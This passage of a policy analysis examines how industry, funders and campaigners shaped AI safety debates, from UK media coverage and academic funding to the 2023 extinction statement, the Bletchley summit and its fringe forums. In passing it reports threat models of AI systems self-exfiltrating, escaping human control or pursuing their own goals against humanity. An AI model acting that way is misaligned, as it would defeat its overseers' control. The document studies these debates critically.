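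This makes it hard to argue that the guidelines replaced regulation in Europe. They may have delayed it, or they may have given the Commission concepts and experience that made a law easier to write. The order of events fits both possibilities, and campaigners were also pressing for legislation then.

### Whom journalists quoted

Companies also supplied much of what the British public read about AI. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of coverage in six mainstream UK news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were tied to industry products, announcements or initiatives. Industry accounted for 33 per cent of the unique sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice the share from academia and six times the share from government. The Reuters Institute's press release for the study, *UK media coverage of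 artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, wrongly gives the 33 per cent as a share of articles.

Journalists often presented AI as a competent solution to public problems, from cancer to renewable energy, and seldom asked whether another solution would work better. Product launches helped to determine when AI was news and what the news was about, which is evidence of agenda-setting but not that companies planned it. Brennen pointed to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting, which could make newsrooms rely more on company announcements even if no company was trying to steer the wider debate. Other concerns still received coverage, with left-leaning outlets emphasising discrimination, biased algorithms and privacy, and right-leaning ones emphasising economics and geopolitics.

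The figures describe articles rather than readers' opinions, and cover only one country before ChatGPT. Other researchers have studied the coverage since then.

### Company money in universities

Many of the academics who might have offered journalists and governments a more independent view had financial ties to the companies. Reuters Institute (2019) recommended academics as sources because they might be more independent. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked for such ties among tenure-track computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched professors' websites and published CVs for grants or awards from 14 companies that they classed as Big Tech, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted professors as working on ethics if they had at least one paper on AI ethics or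 fairness between January 2015 and April 2020.

| Professors | Direct company funding | No such funding | Unknown | Funded, as share of known cases | Funded, as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |

Because funding was unknown in 16 cases, the true share of ethics researchers with company funding could be anywhere from 39 to 71 per cent. The figures also give little support to the idea that companies singled out ethicists, because among professors whose funding was known, those working on AI in general were just as likely to have company funding.

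Abdalla and Abdalla found that 32 of the 33 ethics researchers whose financial associations could be determined, or 97 per cent, had some association with Big Tech. These associations included grants, student fellowships, internships and any past job. Another 16 researchers' associations were unknown, so the confirmed share of all 49 was 65 per cent. The method probably inflates the 97 per cent figure, because a single internship on a CV is enough to establish an association, while ruling one out requires information about a whole career.

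The ties extended to conferences and journals. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics-related workshops at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, had at least one organiser with a present or recent Big Tech affiliation. The exception was a workshop on finance, which featured the heads of AI at four large banks. Abdalla and Abdalla also found 17 opinion pieces on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science*, ten of which had an author with a past or present financial link to one of the companies.

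They compared all this with the tobacco industry. From 1954, American cigarette makers responded to growing evidence that linked smoking to cancer by promising to co-operate with public-health experts and by funding research through a council with distinguished scientific advisers. By 1986 the council had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers, many of them good science. But lawyers often controlled the money, and they refused proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking and favoured projects that might link lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds.

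Abdalla and Abdalla drew four aims from this history: to look socially responsible, to influence universities, to influence what individual scientists study, and to find academics who would be useful allies. They then looked for technology companies doing similar things. For the first aim, they cited the Partnership on AI. One critic thought the presence of the ACLU and MIT there had served mainly to legitimise the companies. For the third, they cited leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone".

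The comparison with tobacco companies is a good guide to where influence might occur. It also counters the common claim that peer review is enough protection, because medical journals had peer review too. But the case against tobacco companies rests on internal documents, released in court, that showed what the companies knew and intended. Abdalla and Abdalla had no equivalent evidence for the technology industry and wrote that they could not prove any intention to influence academia. They also didn't compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded papers, so they did not show that funding changed anyone's findings. They conceded that people largely think technology companies have done more good than harm, and said they chose the tobacco analogy partly for the "negative gut reaction" it would provoke. That reaction may get readers to take conflicts of interest seriously, but it could also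 lead them to assume concealment that nobody has shown.

Financial ties were common among critics as well. Access Now received some funding from technology companies, and its analyst Daniel Leufer said it criticised them when there was reason to but was not "an anti-tech lobby". Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google and had support from a research institute that got about a third of its money from industry. Google had dismissed a critical report on its academic funding because the group behind it took money from Oracle, a rival. If that objection is fair, it applies equally to research funded by Google.

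### A Thousand Cassandras

Coldicutt, Knodel and Williams (2023) report in *A thousand Cassandras* that independent groups had trouble being heard even when they were right. The title refers to the priestess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. They wrote the report in 2022 for the funder Open Society Foundations, which wanted to know whether getting better at anticipating the future would make digital-rights groups more effective. They reviewed existing work and interviewed eleven practitioners from eight countries, including Bolivia, India and Kenya, in December 2021 and January 2022.

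The interviewees mostly rejected the premise. One, a funding adviser who had run a charity, said that such groups constantly spot potential problems but lack the means to respond. Grants usually paid for specific projects with short-term results, which left little money for writing up a warning or following it through. Status also mattered. An interviewee from Nairobi described early work on harmful online content in Kenya, Nigeria, Myanmar and South Sudan. The group doing this work could meet the platform companies but could not get research grants or the companies' data, while researchers from places like Stanford could. Another interviewee had predicted that platforms would not keep the promises in a European self-regulatory code, and recalled that Facebook could bring a report to a meeting and "bamboozle people" with technical language.

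The report's main documented case dates from 2014, when Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett, two Black American bloggers, noticed that Twitter accounts posing as young Black women were posting extreme political opinions. They recognised the fakes from social and linguistic clues and exposed them under the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing. Policymakers and platforms paid little attention at the time, but observers later saw the episode as an early sign of how trolling could damage democratic politics.

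These accounts explain how a correct warning can fail to reach anyone with the power to act on it. They are much weaker evidence that digital-rights groups predict harm unusually well, because they come from eleven people, most of them from the digital-rights field, who recalled warnings that had come true. Nobody counted the warnings that had not. A fair test would collect the groups' predictions in advance and compare them with those of companies and officials.

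Open Society Foundations had the report in early 2022, but Coldicutt's organisation, Careful Industries, did not publish it until October 2023. By then ChatGPT was almost a year old and the British government was about to hold its AI summit. In *A Thousand Cassandras*, a newsletter announcing the publication, Coldicutt (2023) wrote that industry was shaping the summit's agenda while the contributions of British digital civil society were "being minimised".

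## How AI safety came to mean frontier risk in 2023

The summit agenda that Coldicutt objected to took shape in less than three months. Starting in March 2023, two non-profits published short texts about advanced AI that drew attention to existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or that people permanently lose control of their future. Company leaders signed both texts, and one of these leaders took his own proposals to the US Senate. By early June, the British government had announced an international summit on AI safety and introduced the subject by warning that AI could endanger humanity.

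### From an open letter to a summit

In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to steer technology away from large-scale dangers, published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the heads of several AI-focused NGOs and AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories did not know about the letter until the institute asked them to sign it.

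Company heads then helped to make the letter news. Fortune (2023) led its report with Elon Musk of Tesla and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. It also named the chief executives of two AI developers, Stability AI and Conjecture, among more than 1,100 signatories. The institute soon counted over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, though someone had maliciously added a few false names early on. The pause would have held back only a handful of developers for half a year, so they are unlikely to have engineered the demand, although it might have suited rivals who were behind.

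Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company forced her out, promptly published a critical response with colleagues at DAIR, a research institute. They wanted attention to go to concrete, short-term risks (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, *Setting the AI Agenda*, 2024). The Future of Life Institute answered that it cared about those risks too, listing discrimination, misinformation, harm to workers and the concentration of economic power, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act.

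On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Altman proposed an American or global agency to license the most powerful systems (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). When senators pressed him on his worst fear, he mostly avoided specifics, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. But he later said the agency should block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy themselves and escape from their developers' computers.

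Senators of both parties wanted Altman's advice on preventing such problems. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* described his approach as smart, because a company that expects regulation may as well welcome and help shape it. Two years later, Altman asked the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the second text, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did AI professors from Chinese universities and researchers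 who study pandemics and nuclear technology. Executives from Microsoft signed, but leaders from Meta did not.

The sentence named a danger and ranked it, but gave no cause or remedy, two of the four elements in Entman's definition of a frame. This probably made it easier for people with different aims to sign, such as a professor who wanted a pause and a chief executive who wanted a licensing agency. The organisers had kept it short on purpose. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisers hoped to open up discussion.

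The British government took up the warning eight days later. Its announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 June, noted that "dozens of leading experts" had just compared the danger from AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons, and that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May. Apart from Sunak, it quoted five people, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, the American data company Palantir and the British AI firm Faculty. It quoted nobody from a university or a civil-society group. Of the people quoted, only Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind mentioned civil society, listing it among the groups that the summit would bring together.

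The announcement was partly an advertisement for investment in Britain. In it, the government celebrated new London offices for OpenAI and Anthropic and a new European AI headquarters for Palantir, whose chief executive talked about which organisations would "ultimately survive" and did not mention safety. The five quotations show whose approval officials thought worth displaying, but they do not show that companies wrote the summit's agenda, because governments often quote companies when they announce investment.

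### "Frontier AI" and the scope of the summit

Officials described OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as the "three most advanced frontier AI labs". Campaigners were already using the word "frontier": in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had explained that its pause concerned only "frontier runs by the largest of AI development efforts". In July, after the summit had been announced, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body on the safety of frontier models. Companies therefore helped to spread the term, but they were not alone in using it.

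The term "frontier" classifies AI systems by how capable they are, regardless of what they are used for or whom they affect. The systems it covers change with each new model, and the developers are the first to know where the frontier lies. The word "lab" usually follows the term and suggests a research institute, although these organisations also sell products.

The government's guidance then defined the summit's scope in a diagram, which Coldicutt (2023) reproduced in *AI Safety is a Social Problem*. One axis separated narrow AI, which does a particular job, from general AI, and the other showed potential harm. The scope included frontier AI and narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, but not low-risk narrow systems or general models below the frontier. Coldicutt remarked that, as far as she knew, "dangerous capabilities" was not yet a technical term.

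A benefits office that cuts off a claimant because of a computed score had no clear place in the diagram. Its software is narrow and has no dangerous capability in the sense of helping someone build a weapon. If officials rated it as low-risk, it was excluded. If they counted a family's lost income as serious harm, it might have been included, but the diagram did not show whose harm counted or who would measure it. Civil-society groups had spent the summer trying to widen the scope, Coldicutt wrote, and by early October it was clear that they had failed. Many of them said so publicly in an open letter on 30 October.

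In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024) argues that governments and corporations drove all the enthusiasm for AI safety, with little involvement from scholars. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that professors signed the extinction statement. But he is right that other scholars had been studying harm from AI for years. Computer scientists who work on fairness, accountability and ethics had been running two annual conferences since 2018, and the summit's vocabulary drew little on their work.

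### Whether companies invented the concern

The idea that AI could cause human extinction has a long history outside the companies, which counts against some critics' suspicion that they made it up to advertise how powerful their products were. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the idea to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines repeatedly improve themselves. The writer Vernor Vinge popularised it in 1993, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published an influential book about it in 2014. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, has long argued that AI cleverer than people would pursue its own goals and wipe people out.

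An analysis of 30 years of coverage in *The New York Times*, published well before ChatGPT, also found growing concern about losing control of AI (cited in Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026, *Method, Mind, and Morality*). The complaint about distraction predates ChatGPT as well. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in August 2022, experts worried that vivid stories about superintelligence might draw attention away from more pressing issues. The pressure to cut long-term risks from the EU's 2019 guidelines had come from academics.

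The independence of the non-profits is harder to judge. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that predictions of catastrophe shape funding priorities within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Politico reported in 2024 that the Future of Life Institute was backed by a $665 million cryptocurrency fortune from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network. The funder Open Philanthropy got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *Big bang, low bar* mentions a 2023 *Washington Post* article on how Stanford and other elite universities had become "fixated" on an AI apocalypse.

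Technology fortunes therefore paid for a good deal of the work on catastrophic risk. This is different from corporate control, since the company Moskovitz co-founded was the one whose leaders did not sign the extinction statement. The money may explain why safety groups had staff, contacts and a finished text ready in the spring of 2023. Many digital-rights groups relied on short project grants, which left little room for such preparation.

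Journalists amplified the alarm, but they wrote about more than extinction. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analysed 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published on 18 widely read news sites in the United States, Britain and India during the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it. The study used software to label the situations described in each sentence about AI. After the release, these sentences referred more often to leaders and to people making statements, and the label for warnings became up to three times as common.

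Ryazanov and colleagues also had two people read 400 sentences that mentioned danger. Before the release, AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them, and in the rest it was often neutral or even protective. Afterwards it was the source in about two thirds. The increase came partly from specific abuses such as fraud and partly from vague or unspecified threats, whose share roughly doubled to between 28 and 31 per cent, depending on the reader. This is a marked change from the often hopeful British coverage of 2018. But the collection ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so the statement can have caused almost none of the change. The study also doesn't count how many of the leaders were company executives and how many were politicians.

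In Sweden, by contrast, the people who argued publicly about extinction were mostly professors from outside computer science. Bruinsma and colleagues read 74 opinion pieces about AI published in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Near-term risk was the main argument in 31 of them and long-term risk in 11. Articles on near-term risk also increased more after ChatGPT's release. Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term pieces, someone from industry wrote one, and mixed teams wrote two. No politician, NGO or university computer scientist wrote any. One mathematician wrote four. The sample is small, and one of the researchers had co-written two of the articles, though her colleagues coded those.

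### What companies gained from it

A company may benefit from a concern it did not invent. The suspicion is that fear of future models made the developers indispensable as experts and made their own tests the obvious remedy.

The best evidence on the first half of this comes from *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), which analyses six hearings that the Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, starting with Altman's. In these hearings, 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach coded passages of a few lines each and looked for recurring ways of understanding AI.

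Leach writes that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but the study's appendix lists only eight of the 21 witnesses as purely from the industry and three more as partly from it. Two others had left the industry. The rest were mainly academics and people from media companies, along with one state official. Leach classed nobody as a current member of civil society, though one academic, David Evan Harris, was also advising the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which many people would consider a civil-society body. No union or group representing people harmed by AI systems testified.

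Leach found that industry witnesses repeatedly emphasized AI's enormous benefits, its inevitability, and the need for America to stay ahead of China, ideas that had little to do with extinction. Altman said that OpenAI's systems might one day help with climate change and cancer but could not yet do so. Senators tended to omit that qualification. Academics could be just as enthusiastic. Russell, who had helped with the pause letter, put the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said he did not think a pause would happen, because a "gold rush" was under way.

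Leach concludes that industry supplied these ideas and senators adopted them. The quotations only partly support this. An executive of the chip maker Nvidia told the third hearing that the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Leach pairs this with a similar remark by Senator Cory Booker. But Booker made his remark at the first hearing, so he cannot have got it from the executive. Senators may instead have held a common American belief in technology. The study also has no comparison group, such as hearings on the same subject with a different mix of witnesses.

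Senators relied heavily on companies for expertise, but the companies mostly promoted their hopes for AI. They did not all want the same law. Altman proposed licences for powerful models, while Montgomery of IBM wanted "precision regulation" of particular uses, with no rules for the technology itself. Altman also asked senators not to stop the work of smaller companies and open-source developers. A licence that applied only to the largest models would do less to keep out newcomers than critics feared, at least until the newcomers grew.

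The suspicion also extends to testing. Deepak P. notes that the American executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to share safety results with the government, but not with the public. Under such a rule, companies test their own systems and report the results themselves. He wants to see a system's code and training data, its makers' objectives for it, and the reasons for each decision, but he found hardly any discussion of these in the safety debate. Altman had also proposed independent audits, but self-testing was the cheapest option for everyone because the companies already had the models and the staff.

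A company that spread fear to win influence would also be taking a risk. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that frightened voters and officials are likely to demand more regulation, and that tobacco and energy companies usually played dangers down. Some AI companies did the same. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was sceptical of speculative predictions and wanted attention on current problems. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, criticised the focus on doomsday at the Bletchley summit. Executives were therefore on both sides of the debate, and the complaint that existential risk is a distraction came partly from companies.

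### The distraction argument

In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. It argued that the doomsday story encouraged nations to race each other and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that a House of Lords committee later warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers.

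Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophic risks makes individuals less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. The rest saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how much impact they would have.

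The table gives the effect of reading the catastrophic headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
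| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one figure in the lower three rows is negative, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. If people had a limited capacity for worry, all three rows should be negative. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with more people in the third experiment and did not find the drop again. Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

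This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which a frightening headline makes people care less about bias. It doesn't show how a government fills a summit programme. Someone answering a survey can rate both extinction and misinformation highly, but a summit lasts two days and has about 100 places. Once officials decide that a system is out of scope, they have no reason to invite the people who know about its harms, and those people have no session in which to speak. Officials also don't have to follow public opinion. They may listen mostly to a few advisers, which a study of 10,800 ordinary people's worries would not reveal. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments leave open questions about institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. In her own summary, published by the University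 of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Public opinion is a poor explanation of the summit's agenda, because a government looking for the most popular subject would not have chosen frontier risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the least mobilising theme in every demographic group and jobs and children worked best. The Center for AI Safety had cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. Both findings can be true, because people may agree with a warning without acting on it.

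Swoboda and colleagues examined the argument at the level of institutions. In their reconstruction, the argument is that talk of existential risk distracts from real harm today because it has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, allows companies to turn public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. For each effect, they asked whether it existed, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

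Swoboda and colleagues found most of this unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives were prominent because they were already rich and powerful. Politicians also acted on other harms. The American executive order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, and the governor of California signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias might prioritize cleaning up training data, which may do little to prevent extinction.

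Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter. The paper explains its reasoning openly enough for readers to check, and most of it holds up as a reply to the claim that governments in general stopped caring about present harm. Its argument about the Bletchley summit is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues concede that the summit emphasised existential risk, but compare it to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of habitat loss. That comparison would be fairer if the people affected by hiring software or benefit scores had had their own summit, as conservationists do. The scope diagram is direct evidence that officials left some subjects out.

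The focus on existential risk narrowed the summit's agenda, but it may also be why Britain held a summit. The announcement followed the statement so quickly that, without the letter and the statement, Britain seems at least as likely to have held no AI summit as to have held one on discrimination and workers' rights. It therefore doesn't follow that existential risk displaced those subjects from the agenda.

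### What each side feared, and what both wanted

People who work on rights start from existing harms, which victims often cannot see. Deepak P. gives the example of a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons that correlate with gender or race. The software may have passed every quality test, and nobody has hacked it. The applicant would have to prove discrimination, but the system gives no reasons, so they have nothing on which to base a complaint. On this view, if "safe" means only that nothing visibly goes wrong, some victims are left waiting and a company can call the system that harmed them safe. Many of those victims live far from the meetings where AI safety is discussed. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that rich countries' concern with existential risk can mean "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant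 of actual suffering".

People who fear an AI catastrophe start from the fact that it could not be put right afterwards. A court can compensate a rejected applicant and a regulator can withdraw a faulty product, but if an AI system far more capable than people escaped their control, there might be no second chance. Waiting for documented victims, though sensible for most products, is therefore a very bad rule for this kind of danger. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine-learning researchers whose median estimate was a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction once AI reaches human level. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, compared the situation to the period before COVID-19, when the public was not thinking about pandemics.

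Neither argument refutes the other, and the two sides' practical demands overlapped more than the quarrel of 2023 suggested. Both distrusted voluntary promises, wanted binding law, supported the EU's AI Act, and wanted companies to reveal more about their systems to outsiders. The Future of Life Institute also backed the EU's proposed liability directive and American action against misleading claims about AI, which would help people with ordinary complaints as much as anyone. Each side also said that some systems should not exist. Oldenburg and Papyshev quote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the need for an "off switch" for AI development, and DAIR defends refusing to build harmful systems even when engineers know how.

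The two sides differed over who should make decisions about AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev associate the existential-risk side with international control led by experts. DAIR wants the communities that a system affects to have authority over it. A summit for ministers, company heads and a few specialists suited expert-led control much better than community authority.

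## The forums held around the Bletchley summit in 2023

Groups that had failed to widen the Bletchley agenda held their own meetings in London the same week. The People's AI Summit took place on 30 October 2023 and the AI and Society Forum on 31 October. A larger programme of talks called the AI Fringe ran from 30 October to 3 November, overlapping with the official summit on 1 and 2 November. All three covered subjects that ministers had left out, but companies helped organise and pay for the AI Fringe.

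### Coldicutt's case for meeting separately

Coldicutt announced the AI and Society Forum on 7 October and explained why civil society needed it. She began by saying that AI safety is primarily a matter of power and influence. People treat it as a technical puzzle, she thought, because those who care most about technology tend to be technologists. That day a *Financial Times* columnist had regretted the lack of a "political Alan Turing" to crack the code of AI safety. Coldicutt replied that AI safety was a question for the whole of society, because whoever writes the rules for AI will have a great deal of power.

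Britain and others wanted rules that would apply worldwide. Coldicutt was worried about the content of the rules, and she also thought that whoever wrote them would have global power to set new norms outside existing social contracts, the understandings that bind a society and the people who govern it.

She then looked at who would be attending. The summit was closed and invitation-only, and the government had announced it with quotations from five companies. She expected it to be mostly about geopolitics and attracting business to Britain. She admitted that some of this was guesswork, including a jibe that Rishi Sunak might be thinking about his next job. But after a summer of lobbying she doubted that the organisers would welcome any challenge, so she invited campaigners to meet the day before the summit and decide for themselves what to discuss.

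Even if the summit had little to do with the details of governance, as Coldicutt predicted, it could still settle which subjects later rules would cover, so exclusion from it was a real loss for civil society. The same reasoning exposes a weakness in the remedy, because campaigners wrote their agenda on the eve of the summit, weeks after officials had fixed the scope, and nobody at Bletchley had to take any notice of it. Organisers of the UN's parallel forums had run into the same problem with late declarations.

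### The AI and Society Forum

Coldicutt's organisation Promising Trouble offered 154 free tickets, aimed at campaigners, activists and people with direct experience of harm, without a large institution behind them. *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires* (Coldicutt, 2023) puts attendance at about 150. Forty contributors took part in 18 sessions, which covered racial bias, automation in schools, the flow of money through the technology industry, union organising, and the use of AI at borders and in the justice system. Attendees were supposed to shape most of the day themselves.

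Ed Husic, Australia's minister for industry and science, came to the forum in the afternoon for what Coldicutt called a "side conversation". His government joined the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's main statement, the next day. The visit shows that the forum had access to at least one participating government, but Coldicutt does not say what anyone asked Husic to do.

The most direct attempt to write a different agenda was a 45-minute workshop run by Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. According to Freeguard's *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?*, the organisers started with 12 "governance challenges" from an interim report by the House of Commons science and technology committee. These already went well beyond the Bletchley agenda, covering bias, privacy, misinformation and the effects on work as well as existential risk. The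 organisers added the environment, democracy, "people power" and competition.

Participants complained that the challenges were about things rather than people. They suggested eight more, including hidden labour, online safety, "snake oil", regulatory capture, equity and economic growth. Each person then voted for one theme. The five they selected were people power, equity, democracy, regulatory capture and economic growth, none of which was on the committee's list.

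The organisers had suggested two of the five, so only three came from the participants. A single vote is also weak evidence of what people rejected, because someone who chose equity may have cared just as much about privacy. The result is still striking because the committee's list contained many of the present-day harms that critics accused Bletchley of neglecting, and the participants passed over those too. They preferred to discuss who makes the decisions and who benefits, much as Coldicutt had argued they should.

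Small groups then wrote the headline they wanted from their summit and listed the work needed before and after it:

- The people power group wanted "innovation in people over tech", and discussed citizens' juries and companies that workers or users would own as co-operatives.
- The equity group wanted developers to open up their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, and wanted computing power to become a basic utility.
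- The democracy group proposed a treaty on regulatory standards and a non-military "NATO for AI".
- The group on regulatory capture wanted the British government to publish a human rights framework for AI.
- The economic growth group wanted everyone to share in the gains and to have more free time.

Some of these ideas would have divided civil society. People who fear catastrophic misuse of AI often oppose releasing powerful models openly, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. The democracy group worried about a world in which China led on AI, but the British government had invited China to Bletchley. Most of the proposals would also have needed much more work before a sympathetic delegate could have added them to a draft. At the end, the participants each gave the real summit a few words of advice, including "Resist AI" and "Please make this work well".

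### The People's AI Summit

The People's AI Summit worked more like a press campaign. The Citizens, a non-profit journalism organisation, led the coalition behind it, and participants arrived with finished demands and research to publicise. According to The Citizens' *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders Call Out AI Safety*, the participants released a report on harm caused by AI on Meta's platforms, a policy paper from the Institute for Public Policy Research, and an analysis of the official guest list that alleged conflicts of interest. Supporters included the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and Gale Hurd, a film producer who helped conceive *The Terminator*.

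They demanded competition policy that would break up monopolies, regulation that put privacy and safety first, strong oversight to prevent discrimination, and emergency action by the big platforms against election disinformation. Cori Crider, the director of the campaign group Foxglove, also wanted Sunak to get the Digital Markets Bill, which was then before Parliament, into law without letting lobbyists weaken it. This was more specific than a general call to fix AI monopolies because it gave officials an existing text to defend.

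The campaigners also objected to a leaked plan for a global network to co-ordinate AI policy. They feared that a body like the UN's climate panel would let companies "grade their own homework".

### The AI Fringe

The AI Fringe was much larger than the other two forums. Its main talks were at the British Library, with further events in Oxford, Cambridge, Bristol, Edinburgh and elsewhere. AIhub's *AI Fringe* (2023) describes it as running "completely independently" of the summit and aiming to include communities historically left out of the debate. Eleven members of the public followed selected sessions as a People's Panel.

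The AI Fringe was independent of the summit but not of industry. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, spoke on the opening day and thanked Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy, for putting on the events. The AI Fringe's closing paper lists 24 partners. About half were companies or business associations, including Google DeepMind, Accenture, Workday and the trade body techUK. The others included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Open Data Institute, Mozilla and several academic bodies. The paper does not include the amounts paid or separate partners who paid from those who helped in other ways. The AI firm Faculty (2023) did pay, and described itself as a "proud sponsor" when it invited people to cocktails to celebrate "an important milestone for the AI industry".

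Google DeepMind and Faculty had provided quotations for the government's announcement of the summit, and both were on the guest list. In *AI Safety Summit Diary*, Neff (2023) recalls going from the second day of the Fringe to a party at Google DeepMind's headquarters, where Donelan and the Google executive James Manyika gave speeches.

Civil-society groups still used the Fringe to criticise companies and the government. Academics, civil society and industry each wrote a part of the closing paper. The civil-society contributors wrote that there was strong evidence against relying on voluntary codes like those suggested at Bletchley. They asked for a law that would let regulators demand information about AI systems and enforce their decisions. The industry contributors, whose part Faculty edited, also wanted clear rules, but preferred that government develop them in "close partnership with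 industry".

Industry contributors also complained that debate about exceptional future scenarios distracted from AI's immediate effects, and they wanted the government to dispel both hype and doom. Moving the discussion away from existential risk could therefore suit a company that wanted more people to adopt its AI products. A broader agenda did not by itself reduce corporate influence, so the Fringe could not easily address the concern of those at Coldicutt's forum who chose regulatory capture as a theme.

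The same organisations often took part in several forums. Connected by Data ran the workshop at the AI and Society Forum, organised the People's Panel and helped to edit the Fringe's paper. The Ada Lovelace Institute was a partner in the Fringe and also attended Bletchley. Small groups had good reason to take part wherever they could, but the overlap means that the number of forums exaggerates how many separate organisations were involved.

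### The government's case and its own roundtables

The British government had a reasonable argument for a small, narrow summit. In its introduction to the event, it explained that much more powerful models might appear soon and that even developers sometimes struggled to predict what their models could do. It wanted to concentrate on two dangers: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. Misinformation, discrimination and mass automation mattered too, but officials thought national governments and bodies such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 should deal with them. They planned for around 100 participants to keep the discussion focused.

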